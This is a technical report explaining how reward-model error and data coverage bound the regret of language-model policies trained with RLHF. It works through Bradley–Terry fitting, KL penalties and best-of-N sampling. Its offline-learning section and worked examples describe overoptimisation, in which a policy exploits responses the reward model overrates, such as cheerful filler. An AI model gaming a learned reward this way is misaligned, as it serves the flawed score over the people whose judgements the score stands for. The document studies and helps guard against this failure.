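# How reward-model error and data coverage bound the regret of a policy trained on human comparisons

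## Background: training a policy on a reward learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People choose the better of two answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA 2 were all trained with some version of this method.

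The reward model's score is an estimate, since it is learned from a limited number of noisy choices that people made between answers. A language model trained on that score can end up worse, as judged by the same people, than it could have been. A regret bound puts an upper limit on this shortfall, in terms of how many comparisons people made and which answers they compared.

### The pipeline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, a cycle ride to the beach the next day. One model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and includes questions about what to bring and do. Another model's summary mentions the first date, the cycling and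 his nerves. Both are fair, and most readers would find it easier to pick one than to write the ideal summary themselves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as a main reason for collecting comparisons.

Training starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate human-written summaries, and proceeds in three steps. First, hired labellers read a post with two summaries and pick the better one; Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. Second, the researchers fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model is the starting model with an added output layer that produces a single number for a post and a summary. Third, the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation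 (PPO), which changes the model in small, limited steps.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used the same steps to train InstructGPT on general requests, with about 40 contractors as labellers.

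### Policies, value and regret

We denote a prompt (the Reddit post) by x and a response (a summary) by y. Prompts come from a distribution ρ. A policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response y given a prompt x, so a language model is a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training. The compared responses come from the data distribution μ. Often μ equals π_ref, but Stiennon and colleagues used summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and various baselines, as well as summaries written by the posters themselves.

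The true reward r*(x, y) is the unknown function that, by assumption, the labellers' choices reflect. The learned reward r̂(x, y) is the estimate of it that the reward model computes. The value of a policy is its expected true reward:

J(π) = E[ r*(x, y) ], with x drawn from ρ and y drawn from π(· | x).

The best policy π* has the highest value, and π̂ is the policy that comes out of training against r̂. The regret, or suboptimality, of π̂ is the shortfall

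J(π*) − J(π̂).

Suppose the beach post had only two possible summaries, a fuller one with true reward 1 and a plainer one with true reward 0. The best policy always writes the fuller one and has value 1. A policy that writes it 60% of the time has value 0.6 and regret 0.4. Theorists sometimes measure regret against another good policy, because the data may contain much more information about that policy than about the best one. In those results, π* stands for the policy that regret is measured against.

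This set-up is a contextual bandit, a simple reinforcement learning problem in which a context arrives, the learner takes one action and receives a reward, and the episode ends. A language model produces its response token by token, so one could also treat each token as a separate action. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains why theorists rarely need to. Only the text so far changes between tokens, and it changes deterministically, so nothing is lost by treating the whole response as one action. The set of possible actions is then enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, more than 10^200 strings are possible at the length that Stiennon and colleagues allowed.

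### From choices to a reward model

Nobody observes r* directly. The standard link between reward and choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r*(x, y₁)) / [exp(r*(x, y₁)) + exp(r*(x, y₂))] = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the two rewards are equal, the choice is a coin flip. With a gap of 1 the better response wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

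Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This rate is lower than the probability p that a single labeller picks the better response, because two labellers who choose independently agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A gap of 1 gives p of about 0.73 and agreement of only 61%. Agreement of 72.6% requires p of about 0.84, or a gap of about 1.6 if all pairs had the same gap. Under these assumptions, roughly one label in six favours the worse response.

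The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every summary of the beach post leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result that two reward functions produce the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x). No number of comparisons can distinguish them. This does not affect regret, because adding f(x) changes the value of every policy by the same amount, the average of f over prompts, which cancels in J(π*) − J(π̂). But it does make scores incomparable across prompts, so a summary that scores 3 on one post is not necessarily better than a summary that scores 2 on another.

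Practitioners therefore fix the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) require the reward's parameters to sum to zero in their theoretical analysis, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Enough comparisons do determine the scale, because doubling a gap from 1 to 2 raises the choice probability from 73% to 88%.

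Fitting the reward model means choosing, from some class of candidate functions, the one under which the observed choices were most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation. If labeller i saw prompt xᵢ, chose yᵢ⁺ and rejected yᵢ⁻, then r̂ is the candidate r that maximises

Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ).

The log-likelihood of a comparison is log 0.73, or −0.31, under a candidate reward function that scores the chosen summary 1 point higher than the other, and −1.31 under one that scores it 1 point lower. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, fitting it reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

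Most theoretical results are stated for n independent comparisons, but the comparisons in real datasets are not always independent. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same ranking were strongly correlated, so the effective n was well below the number of pairs, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate data points.

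It is also possible that r* does not exist. Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B with log odds of 1 and B beats C with log odds of 1, A must beat C with log odds of 2, or 88% of the time. If people choose A over C only 73% of the time, no assignment of scores fits all three pairs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a reward reproducing the choices exists exactly when the log odds sum to zero around every such cycle, and that this condition generally fails when people attend more closely to some comparisons than to others. Labellers may also want different things. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on four groups of labellers and predicting the choices of a fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for the labellers whose choices had gone into training. A single shared reward was a tolerable approximation for these labellers, but they were all hired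 for one project, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. Most regret bounds keep Bradley–Terry, though some theorists drop it; *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) begins with a general model that assigns a probability to each pair directly.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

In practice the third step rarely maximises r̂ alone. It also charges the policy for moving away from π_ref, and the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

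KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], with x drawn from ρ and y from π(· | x).

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows as π gives more probability to responses that π_ref rarely produces, and it is infinite if π ever produces a response that π_ref never would. If π_ref writes each of the two beach summaries half the time, a policy that always writes the fuller one has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

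E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β > 0 sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's summaries close to those the reward model saw in training.

The solution has a closed form. For any reward r, the best policy under the penalty is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

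where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. So the penalised optimum takes the reference policy and tilts it towards high reward. In the example, with rewards 1 and 0 and β = 1, it writes the fuller summary 73% of the time; with β = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, stress the contrast with ordinary bandit theory, where the best policy simply takes the highest-reward action every time. Here the best policy is random.

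Papers define J differently. Song and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues include the penalty in the value, so their best policy is the tilted one. Zhu and colleagues leave it out, and so does *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025). The difference matters when comparing bounds, because a policy can have no regret on the penalised objective and considerable regret on the plain one. In the example with β = 1, the penalised optimum falls 0.27 short of the best true reward. In this report, J means expected true reward without the penalty unless otherwise stated.

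Rafailov and colleagues used the closed form to derive direct preference optimisation (DPO). Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry likelihood with β times the log-ratio of the two policies, and fits the policy directly to the labellers' choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

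### Why the problem is offline

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed dataset that some other policy collected. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the actions nobody took, because the learner does not know their consequences and cannot try them. Preference training has this structure too. Song and colleagues call such training "online" because the policy writes new responses throughout the third step, but the reward model that scores those responses was trained only on labellers' judgements of responses drawn from μ. New human judgements would enter if people labelled new responses as training went on, which is what Xiong and colleagues mean by online learning. In practice developers do sometimes collect another batch of labels, but the problem is still offline between batches.

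In ordinary supervised learning, the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, so accuracy on held-out data is a fair guide to performance. This no longer holds when a policy is trained on r̂, because training deliberately changes the distribution. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the task as answering "what if" questions, because the policy has to do something the data do not show to improve on the behaviour in the data. The data come from μ, but optimisation determines where the reward model is queried and favours responses where r̂ is high. These include both good responses and responses that r̂ overrates.

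Suppose there is a third summary of the beach post, a string of cheerful filler that no policy behind μ ever wrote. Its true reward is −3, but the reward model, which was trained on nothing like it, scores it at 4. No comparison in the dataset contradicts that score, and the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from μ could still be excellent. A policy that maximises r̂ without a penalty writes the filler every time and has a regret of 4. More comparisons drawn from μ would not help, since none of them would include the filler. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this risk, noting that their reward model had been trained on only a "relatively narrow distribution of summaries". In practice, the problem appears as overoptimisation, where true reward falls as training pushes the policy further towards a high learned reward.

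Given n comparisons of responses drawn from μ, how large the regret J(π*) − J(π̂) can be depends on two quantities. The first is the error of r̂ on responses like those the labellers saw, and the second is how far the relevant policies' responses differ from those (coverage). Buying more of the same comparisons reduces the first. How the two combine determines whether this lowers regret by much, or whether the money would be better spent on different comparisons or a different training method.

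## Splitting regret into reward error and coverage

Regret compares two policies by the true reward, which nobody can compute. The learned reward is available, so the derivation starts by bringing it in. Let Ĵ(π) be a policy's expected learned reward, just as J(π) is its expected true reward. Adding and subtracting Ĵ(π*) and Ĵ(π̂) gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

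The first bracket is the error of r̂ at the best policy, π*, which is positive when r̂ underestimates that policy's reward. The last bracket is the error at the trained policy, which is positive when r̂ overestimates that policy's reward. The middle bracket is the learned reward of π* minus that of the trained policy. It is at most zero if the trained policy exactly optimises r̂, because no policy then has a higher learned reward. The split is an identity, so it holds whatever method produced r̂. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved the general version, for problems in which the learner takes many actions in sequence, in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*

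### A worked example

Take a single prompt with three possible responses.

| Response | Probability in the data | True reward | Learned reward | Error of r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.50 |

This reward model is good by the usual measure, root-mean-square error on the data, which is √(0.50 × 0.05² + 0.49 × 0.05² + 0.01 × 0.50²), or about 0.07. The large error on C hardly shows in this figure because only about 2% of comparisons would include C.

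The best policy always gives B, and a policy that maximises r̂ always gives C. The error at the best policy is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05, the learned-reward gap is 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15, and the error at the trained policy is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The regret is therefore 0.05 − 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.40, nearly six times the root-mean-square error. Leaving the policy at the data distribution would have given a regret of only 0.05.

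The shift f(x) that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt cancels between the first and last terms. If we add 5 to all three learned rewards, those terms become −4.95 and 5.50, and the regret is still 0.40, but the root-mean-square error rises from 0.07 to about 5. A useful measure of reward error must therefore be unaffected by these shifts. The simplest way to achieve this is to subtract the average error under μ for each prompt before squaring, which gives the variance of the error. Comparisons are informative about exactly this quantity, since the expected squared difference between the errors of two independent responses from μ is twice the variance. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states its regret bound for the KL-penalised objective in terms of this variance.

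From here on, ε is the statistical error, measured as the root-mean-square error under μ after this correction. How fast it falls with the number of comparisons is a separate question. In the example the average error is only 0.0055, so ε is still 0.07.

### Why the trained policy's error is usually the larger one

If r̂ is an unbiased estimate for each response, its error at π* averages to zero over repeated datasets, because the best policy does not depend on the data. The error at π̂ need not average to zero, because the same noisy estimates determine which response the trained policy gives. Jin and colleagues call the error at π̂ "spurious correlation" for this reason, and the error at π* "intrinsic uncertainty".

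Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the learned reward of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The highest learned reward is then about 0.5 too high on average. Uneven data make this worse, because a response that appears once has a much noisier estimate than one that appears a hundred times, and so is more likely to have the highest learned reward by luck. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that observes noisy numerical rewards and chooses a worthless action only because the dataset contains so few trials of it.

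Overrating a response causes regret only if the response is also worse than the alternatives, as C is. With 100 equally good responses, the regret is zero whichever one the policy gives, because the overestimate of 0.5 at π̂ cancels against the learned-reward gap, which averages −0.5. Most derivations replace the gap with zero because its size depends on π*, and this loosens the resulting bounds by that amount (0.15 in the example). *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which studies how to pick among sampled responses, keeps a gain term of this kind and subtracts it from the reward error. In that setting, giving more weight to the highest-scoring responses increases both the gain and the reward error, which have opposite effects on regret.

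Real optimisers are not exact, so the gap, which we can call optimisation error, can be positive. Reducing it reliably reduces regret only if the error at π̂ does not grow by a larger amount in the process. Suppose training samples too few responses ever to come across C, and settles on A. The three terms are then 0.05, 0 and 0.05, and the regret is 0.10. The policy falls 0.15 short of the highest possible learned reward, but it is much better than one that chooses C.

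A penalty for leaving the reference policy also changes the middle term. If J includes the penalty, so does Ĵ, and the penalty cancels in the two reward-error terms, so the split has the same form as before. If training includes the penalty but J does not, the middle term can be positive even for an exact optimiser of the penalised objective, because the penalty can keep π̂ closer to π_ref than π* is. The middle term is then at most β[KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)].

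### From error on the data to error at a policy

The reward-error terms are averages under π* and π̂, while the data are informative about averages under μ. Let e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y), after subtracting any shift, and let w = π(y | x)/μ(y | x) be the density ratio, which is 100 for a policy that always gives C. An average under π is the same as a weighted average under μ, with w as the weight:

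E_π[ |e| ] = E_μ[ w · |e| ].

This step requires μ to give some probability to every response that π gives. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the root-mean-squares of its two factors, then yields

E_π[ |e| ] ≤ √(E_μ[w²]) · √(E_μ[e²]).

The second factor is ε. The first is the square root of the coverage coefficient, because averaging w² under μ is the same as averaging w under π, and this is the definition of C(π). Hence

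error under π ≤ √C(π) · ε.

Coverage multiplies the statistical error. When π = μ, the coefficient is 1 and the policy's error is no larger than the error on the data. For a policy that always gives one particular response to each prompt, C(π) is the average over prompts of one divided by that response's probability in the data, as *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) defines it. In the example, C(π) is 1/0.49, or about 2, for the best policy and 1/0.01 = 100 for the trained one. The inequality bounds the error by 0.10 for the best policy and 0.70 for the trained one, while the actual errors are 0.05 and 0.50. Adding the two bounds and dropping the gap gives a regret bound of 0.80, twice the true value of 0.40.

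Some of this slack can be avoided by applying Cauchy–Schwarz once, to the difference between the two density ratios, because regret depends on the difference between the two reward errors. For policies that give different responses, this yields √(C(π*) + C(π̂)) · ε, or 0.71 in the example. The rest of the slack comes from errors on responses that the policy never gives. If r̂ had been exactly right about A and B, the root-mean-square error before correcting for the shift would have been 0.05, and the bound at the trained policy would have been 10 × 0.05 = 0.50, which is exact. The inequality is tight when the size of the error is proportional to the density ratio, so that the error is largest on the responses whose probability under the policy is highest relative to the data.

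In general, no method that chooses responses using only r̂ and the reference policy can avoid the factor √C. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows this with ε measured under the reference policy. For any such method, and any coverage level C from 16 up to the largest that any policy has, there are a true reward and a learned reward with error ε for which the method's regret against some policy with coverage at most C is at least ¼ · √C · ε. The C in this result describes only the policy to be matched. Pessimistic methods come within a constant factor of this limit because they remove the dependence on the coverage of π̂.

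This inequality describes a worst case and ignores the sign of the error. A reward model that underrates bad responses has a large ε but causes no harm. Huang and colleagues found something close to this when they sampled many answers from the language model Gemma-2-2B to one grade-school maths problem. The reward model ARMO-RM scored some correct answers above every incorrect one, so taking the top-scoring answer from a large enough sample would always give a correct answer, whatever the average error.

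### Cutting off the rare responses

The product form becomes too loose to be useful when a policy gives a few responses that are extremely rare in the data. Suppose π behaves almost exactly like μ, except that 1% of the time it gives a response that μ produces once in a billion. The density ratio there is ten million, so that one response contributes 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 to C(π). With ε = 0.07, the bound on the error is 22, which is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Yet the policy is at most slightly worse than μ, because it gives the rare response only 1% of the time.

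An additive bound fits this case better. Choose a threshold M and treat the responses on either side of it separately. Where w is at most M, the average of w² under μ is at most M times the average of w, which is at most 1. Cauchy–Schwarz then limits the contribution of these responses to √M · ε. Where w exceeds M, the data may say almost nothing about the reward, so we assume the largest possible error, R, each time π gives such a response. Together,

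error under π ≤ √M · ε + R · P_π(w > M),

where P_π(w > M) is the probability that π gives a response with a density ratio above M. In the case above, M = 1 gives 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.08 instead of 22. The bound also survives if μ never produces the strange response, when C(π) is infinite and the product form has no content.

A policy may also stay close to the data on nearly all prompts and depart from it completely on a few unusual ones. Those few can dominate C(π), which averages the ratio over all prompts, but they add at most R times their share of the prompts to the additive bound.

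But the additive form can be worse than the product form. If all we know about a policy is its average ratio C(π), Markov's inequality gives P_π(w > M) ≤ C(π)/M, and the best choice of M gives an additive bound of about 1.9 · (R · C(π) · ε²)^(1/3). With R = 1, C(π) = 4 and ε = 0.07, this bound is 0.51, while the product form gives 0.14. If ε falls to 0.01, the bounds are 0.14 and 0.02 respectively. The product form is better for a policy with moderate ratios everywhere. For a policy that always gives C, both forms give 0.70, because the only useful threshold in the additive form is 100.

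The additive form requires the whole distribution of the density ratio, not just its mean. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), which studies how well a pretrained model covers good responses, calls the distribution of the logarithm of such a ratio the "coverage profile" and notes that the KL divergence is only its average. In the one-in-a-billion case, KL(π ‖ μ) is just 0.15, so a developer who monitored only the KL divergence would see nothing unusual. When μ is a known policy such as π_ref, the developer can estimate the profile of π̂ by sampling from π̂ and computing the ratio for each response. The profile of π* remains unknown because π* itself is unknown.

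The two forms also differ in how much more data helps. In the product form, halving ε halves the bound, however bad the coverage. In the additive form, more comparisons from μ directly reduce only the first term. They can reduce the second indirectly, because a smaller ε leaves room to raise M, and fewer responses then lie above the threshold. But if π gives 5% of its probability to responses that μ never produces, the second term is at least 0.05 · R at every M, however many comparisons the developer collects.

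### Best-of-N as an additive bound

Best-of-N sampling shows the trade-off in a method that people use. It draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest learned reward. No response can come out more than N times as often as π_ref produces it, so the density ratio never exceeds N, and with μ = π_ref the error at π̂ is at most √N · ε. A small N is thus a safeguard against overrated responses, but it also limits the chance of finding a good one. Huang and colleagues proved that, once N is somewhat larger than C(π*), the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

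R · C(π*) · log(R/ε)/N + √N · ε,

where R is now the upper end of a reward scale that starts at 0. The first term falls with N and the second rises.

In the three-response example, a single draw from the data distribution has an expected regret of 0.05. With 10 draws, C appears about 10% of the time and the expected regret is 0.08. With 100 draws, C appears 63% of the time and the expected regret is 0.27, and with 1,000 draws it is almost 0.40. More computation makes this policy steadily worse because A and B have the same learned reward, so extra draws only add chances of finding C.

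With the best choice of N, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), as in the additive bound above when only C(π) is known. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N cannot achieve a better exponent in general. For small ε, this is considerably worse than the product form, which is proportional to ε. In their experiments on a set of grade-school maths problems, best-of-N raised the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B by 64% relative to its starting level when ARMO-RM scored the answers, and lowered it by 12% when a weaker reward model, OASST, scored them.

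One can also enforce the threshold directly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), which measures quality by how often a response beats another, analyses a version of best-of-N whose density ratio stays below a chosen M however many responses it draws. In the three-response example, setting M = 2 would limit C to at most 2% of the policy's responses. The regret would then be at most 0.11, which happens if the policy breaks the tie between A and B the wrong way.

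### Further terms in a full training pipeline

So far the optimiser has used Ĵ itself. In practice, developers estimate Ĵ from a finite set of prompts and sampled responses, and many also clip extreme values of the KL penalty to keep training stable. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) bounded the effect of estimation and clipping on one policy by comparing the objective a developer measures with the policy's true penalised value.

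Let the developer draw m prompts and sample K responses to each. The estimate of the penalty uses log(π/π_ref) for each response, clipped to lie between −τ and τ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured and true objectives differ by at most the sum of three terms:

- sampling error: (1 + 2βτ) · [√(log(4/δ)/(2m)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2mK))]
- reward shift: √C(π) · ε
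- KL clipping: β times the average amount by which |log(π/π_ref)| exceeds τ, counting zero where it does not.

The reward-shift term has the same product form, and Tang and colleagues' coefficient is √C(π) in this report's notation. Their ε is the plain root-mean-square error. A common shift matters here because the bound concerns the value of one policy, with no second policy to cancel the shift.

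With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.05, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is at most 0.11. With 10,000 prompts it is at most 0.03. The reward-shift term for a policy that always gives C would be 0.70 in both cases, since neither more prompts nor more sampled responses improve the reward model. Using 4,000 prompts with one response each gives a sampling bound of 0.07, so if every response takes the same compute, adding prompts is better than adding responses per prompt. But processing a new prompt also takes compute. If it takes eight times as much as generating one more response, four responses per prompt is the best choice under this bound.

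Clipping with a low τ makes the measured penalty less noisy but changes the objective, and more sampling doesn't undo that change. Tang and colleagues show that the bound is smallest when the developer clips a fraction of responses equal to twice the term in square brackets in the sampling error. That fraction is 14% with 1,000 prompts and 4% with 10,000. They describe this rule as a heuristic when the developer sets τ from the same sample.

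The analysis also allows the prompts to change between labelling and use. √C(π) is then at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. Suppose coding requests make up 5% of the labelled prompts and half of the prompts in use. The factor for prompts is then √(0.5²/0.05 + 0.5²/0.95), about 2.3, so the bound on the reward error more than doubles even if the policy answers every prompt as before.

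Regret involves two policies, so this result does not yet bound it. If π̂ maximises the measured objective, its penalised regret is at most the difference between measured and true objectives at π* plus the same difference at π̂. But the developer chose π̂ by looking at the sample, so a guarantee for a policy fixed in advance does not apply to it. Tang and colleagues give a second theorem for policies that depend on the sample, with a larger sampling term. For a developer who picks the best of 100 saved versions of a model, that term grows by a factor of about 1.5.

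*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides penalised regret differently. The learner maximises the average objective over m training prompts, and its regret is the sum of three errors. The concentration error is the difference between the best policy's value on all prompts and the highest value attainable on the training prompts. The optimisation error is how far the trained policy falls short of that highest value on the training prompts. The generalisation error is the difference between the trained policy's value on the training prompts and its value on all prompts.

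The bound has no term for reward estimation because Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is available for any response. They also assume that it is a weighted sum of known features, and that the training prompts come to cover nearly all of the feature space as their number m grows. Under these assumptions the regret falls as m^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms, if the optimiser is exact. Gradient ascent adds a term of order T^(−1/4) after T steps, and the stochastic version, which uses one prompt per step, adds one of order T^(−1/8). To keep these terms from dominating, T has to grow as m² and m⁴ respectively. With 1,000 prompts, that would mean roughly a million or a trillion steps, so the optimisation part of the bound is probably far from tight. Their simulations, with 24 and 32 features, agreed with the predicted m^(−1/2) dependence.

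This result involves no reward error, so it complements the three-part split. If r̂ is also a weighted sum of the features, it can replace the true reward throughout the analysis of Li and colleagues. Their theorem then bounds the learned-reward gap, which analyses of reward error usually set to zero by assuming an exact optimiser. The theorem does not bound the errors at π* and π̂, which depend on the comparisons.

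## Estimating the reward from comparisons

If the class of candidate rewards contains r*, the statistical error ε falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. For a given n, ε depends on how many unknowns the reward model has and how closely matched the compared responses were.

### A bound for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues study rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). In a language model, φ(x, y) could be the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. Training then keeps the earlier layers fixed and adjusts only the weights θ. They assume that every feature vector has length at most L, and that the true weights θ* and all candidate weights have length at most B.

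For comparison i, let zᵢ be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and let S be the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the n comparisons, a d × d matrix. Then for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

√( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ (S + λI) (θ̂ − θ*) ) ≤ c · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ),

where I is the identity matrix, c is a universal constant and

γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

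The product (θ̂ − θ*) · zᵢ is the error in the estimated reward gap between the two responses in comparison i. When λ = 0, the left-hand side is the root-mean-square of these errors. If the two responses are independent draws from μ, it is about √2 · ε.

The proof compares the curvature of the likelihood with the noise in its gradient. Let the loss be the negative average log-likelihood, and let Δ = θ̂ − θ*.

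1. The second derivative of the loss is the average of σ′(θ · zᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ, where σ′(u) = 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)) is the slope of the logistic function. This slope is smallest at the largest gaps, where it equals γ, so the loss at θ̂ lies at least (γ/2) ΔᵀSΔ above its tangent at θ*.
2. At θ*, each comparison contributes to the gradient its zᵢ times the difference between the predicted probability and the actual label. These contributions average to zero. With n independent comparisons and d directions, the length of the gradient is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), in the norm that matches the one on the left-hand side.
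3. Since θ̂ minimises the loss, its loss is no higher than that of θ*. The rise due to curvature therefore cannot exceed the fall along the gradient, so (γ/2) · ‖Δ‖² ≤ ‖gradient‖ · ‖Δ‖. Dividing by ‖Δ‖ gives the first term of the bound.

The λ term is needed only if S is not invertible, that is, when the comparisons leave some direction of θ undetermined. Adding λI contributes at most a multiple of λB², because ‖Δ‖ cannot exceed 2B. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms equal, so the bound still falls as 1/√n.

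### Directions that nobody compared

Suppose a summary has two yes/no features, accuracy and brevity, with true weights 1 and 0.5. Labellers make 10,000 comparisons, 9,900 between summaries that differ only in accuracy and 100 between summaries that differ only in brevity. S is diagonal, with entries 0.99 and 0.01. An error of 0.2 in the brevity weight adds 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004 to the squared norm, about as much as an error of 0.02 in the accuracy weight. Errors in the brevity weight count for less in the norm because the data contain less information about that weight. These two errors are close to the large-sample standard errors, which are 0.21 for brevity and 0.02 for accuracy.

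If no comparison involved a difference in brevity, the second entry of S would be zero. The labels would have the same distribution whatever the brevity weight was, so no method could estimate that weight from the labels. The error measured in the norm could still be tiny, however wrong the reward model was about brevity.

Some undetermined directions in the reward weights are harmless because they don't change the gap between responses' rewards. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them leaves the first weight undetermined, but that weight adds the same amount to both rewards. If instead each response has its own score, the comparisons form a network in which responses are nodes and each compared pair is linked. If the network is connected, the data determine the gap between any two responses. If labellers compare A only with B and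 C only with D, the gap between A and C remains unknown.

### Lopsided comparisons

The bound includes the factor γ because a near-certain comparison carries little information. The better response wins 99.75% of the time at a reward gap of 6 and 99.91% at a gap of 7. In 1,000 comparisons, the worse response would win two or three times in the first case and about once in the second, so the two gaps are hard to tell apart. Gaps of 0 and 1 are easy to tell apart with the same number of comparisons, since the win rates are 50% and 73%.

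The number of comparisons needed for a given error is proportional to 1/γ² in the bound. Raising LB from 1 to 3 reduces γ from 0.197 to 0.045 and multiplies that number by about 19. This factor may be too low, because two feature vectors of length L can point in opposite directions, which allows a gap as large as 2LB. Zhu and colleagues use 2LB as the exponent in their proof. With 2LB in place of LB, the same change multiplies the number of comparisons by about 1,800.

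Part of this dependence is an artefact of the proof. In large samples, the covariance of θ̂ is 1/n times the inverse of the average of σ′(θ* · z) zzᵀ, a standard result that *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses as its baseline. The slope σ′ enters this formula only once because a near-certain comparison also has little noise in its label, which the proof ignores. If every comparison had a gap of LB, raising LB from 1 to 3 would take 4.4 times as many comparisons, not 19. The formula also averages the slope over the comparisons instead of taking its smallest value.

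We can roughly estimate ε for a reward model with 2,000 features fitted to the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. If every gap is 1.6, the value that matched the agreement rate between InstructGPT's labellers, the formula gives a root-mean-square error of 0.47 in the gaps, or an ε of about 0.33. The bound with c = 1 and LB = 1.6 gives 1.26 for the gaps. A gap of 1.6 requires less than twice as many comparisons as evenly matched responses for the same accuracy, so for data like these the number of features matters more than γ.

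Whether the remaining exponential dependence is real depends on the mix of gaps in the data. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, analyse normally distributed features, which make the gaps normally distributed too, with some standard deviation s. When s is large, roughly 1/s of the comparisons are still close, and these are informative. Chardon and colleagues prove that n of order s · (d + log(1/δ)) is both necessary and sufficient for a maximum-likelihood estimate to exist. With fewer comparisons, some θ is likely to predict every label correctly, and the likelihood keeps rising as that θ is scaled up. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by capping the length of θ at B. Once the estimate exists, its excess log loss, meaning how much worse it predicts new choices than θ* does, is at most of order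 (d + log(1/δ))/n, whatever s is.

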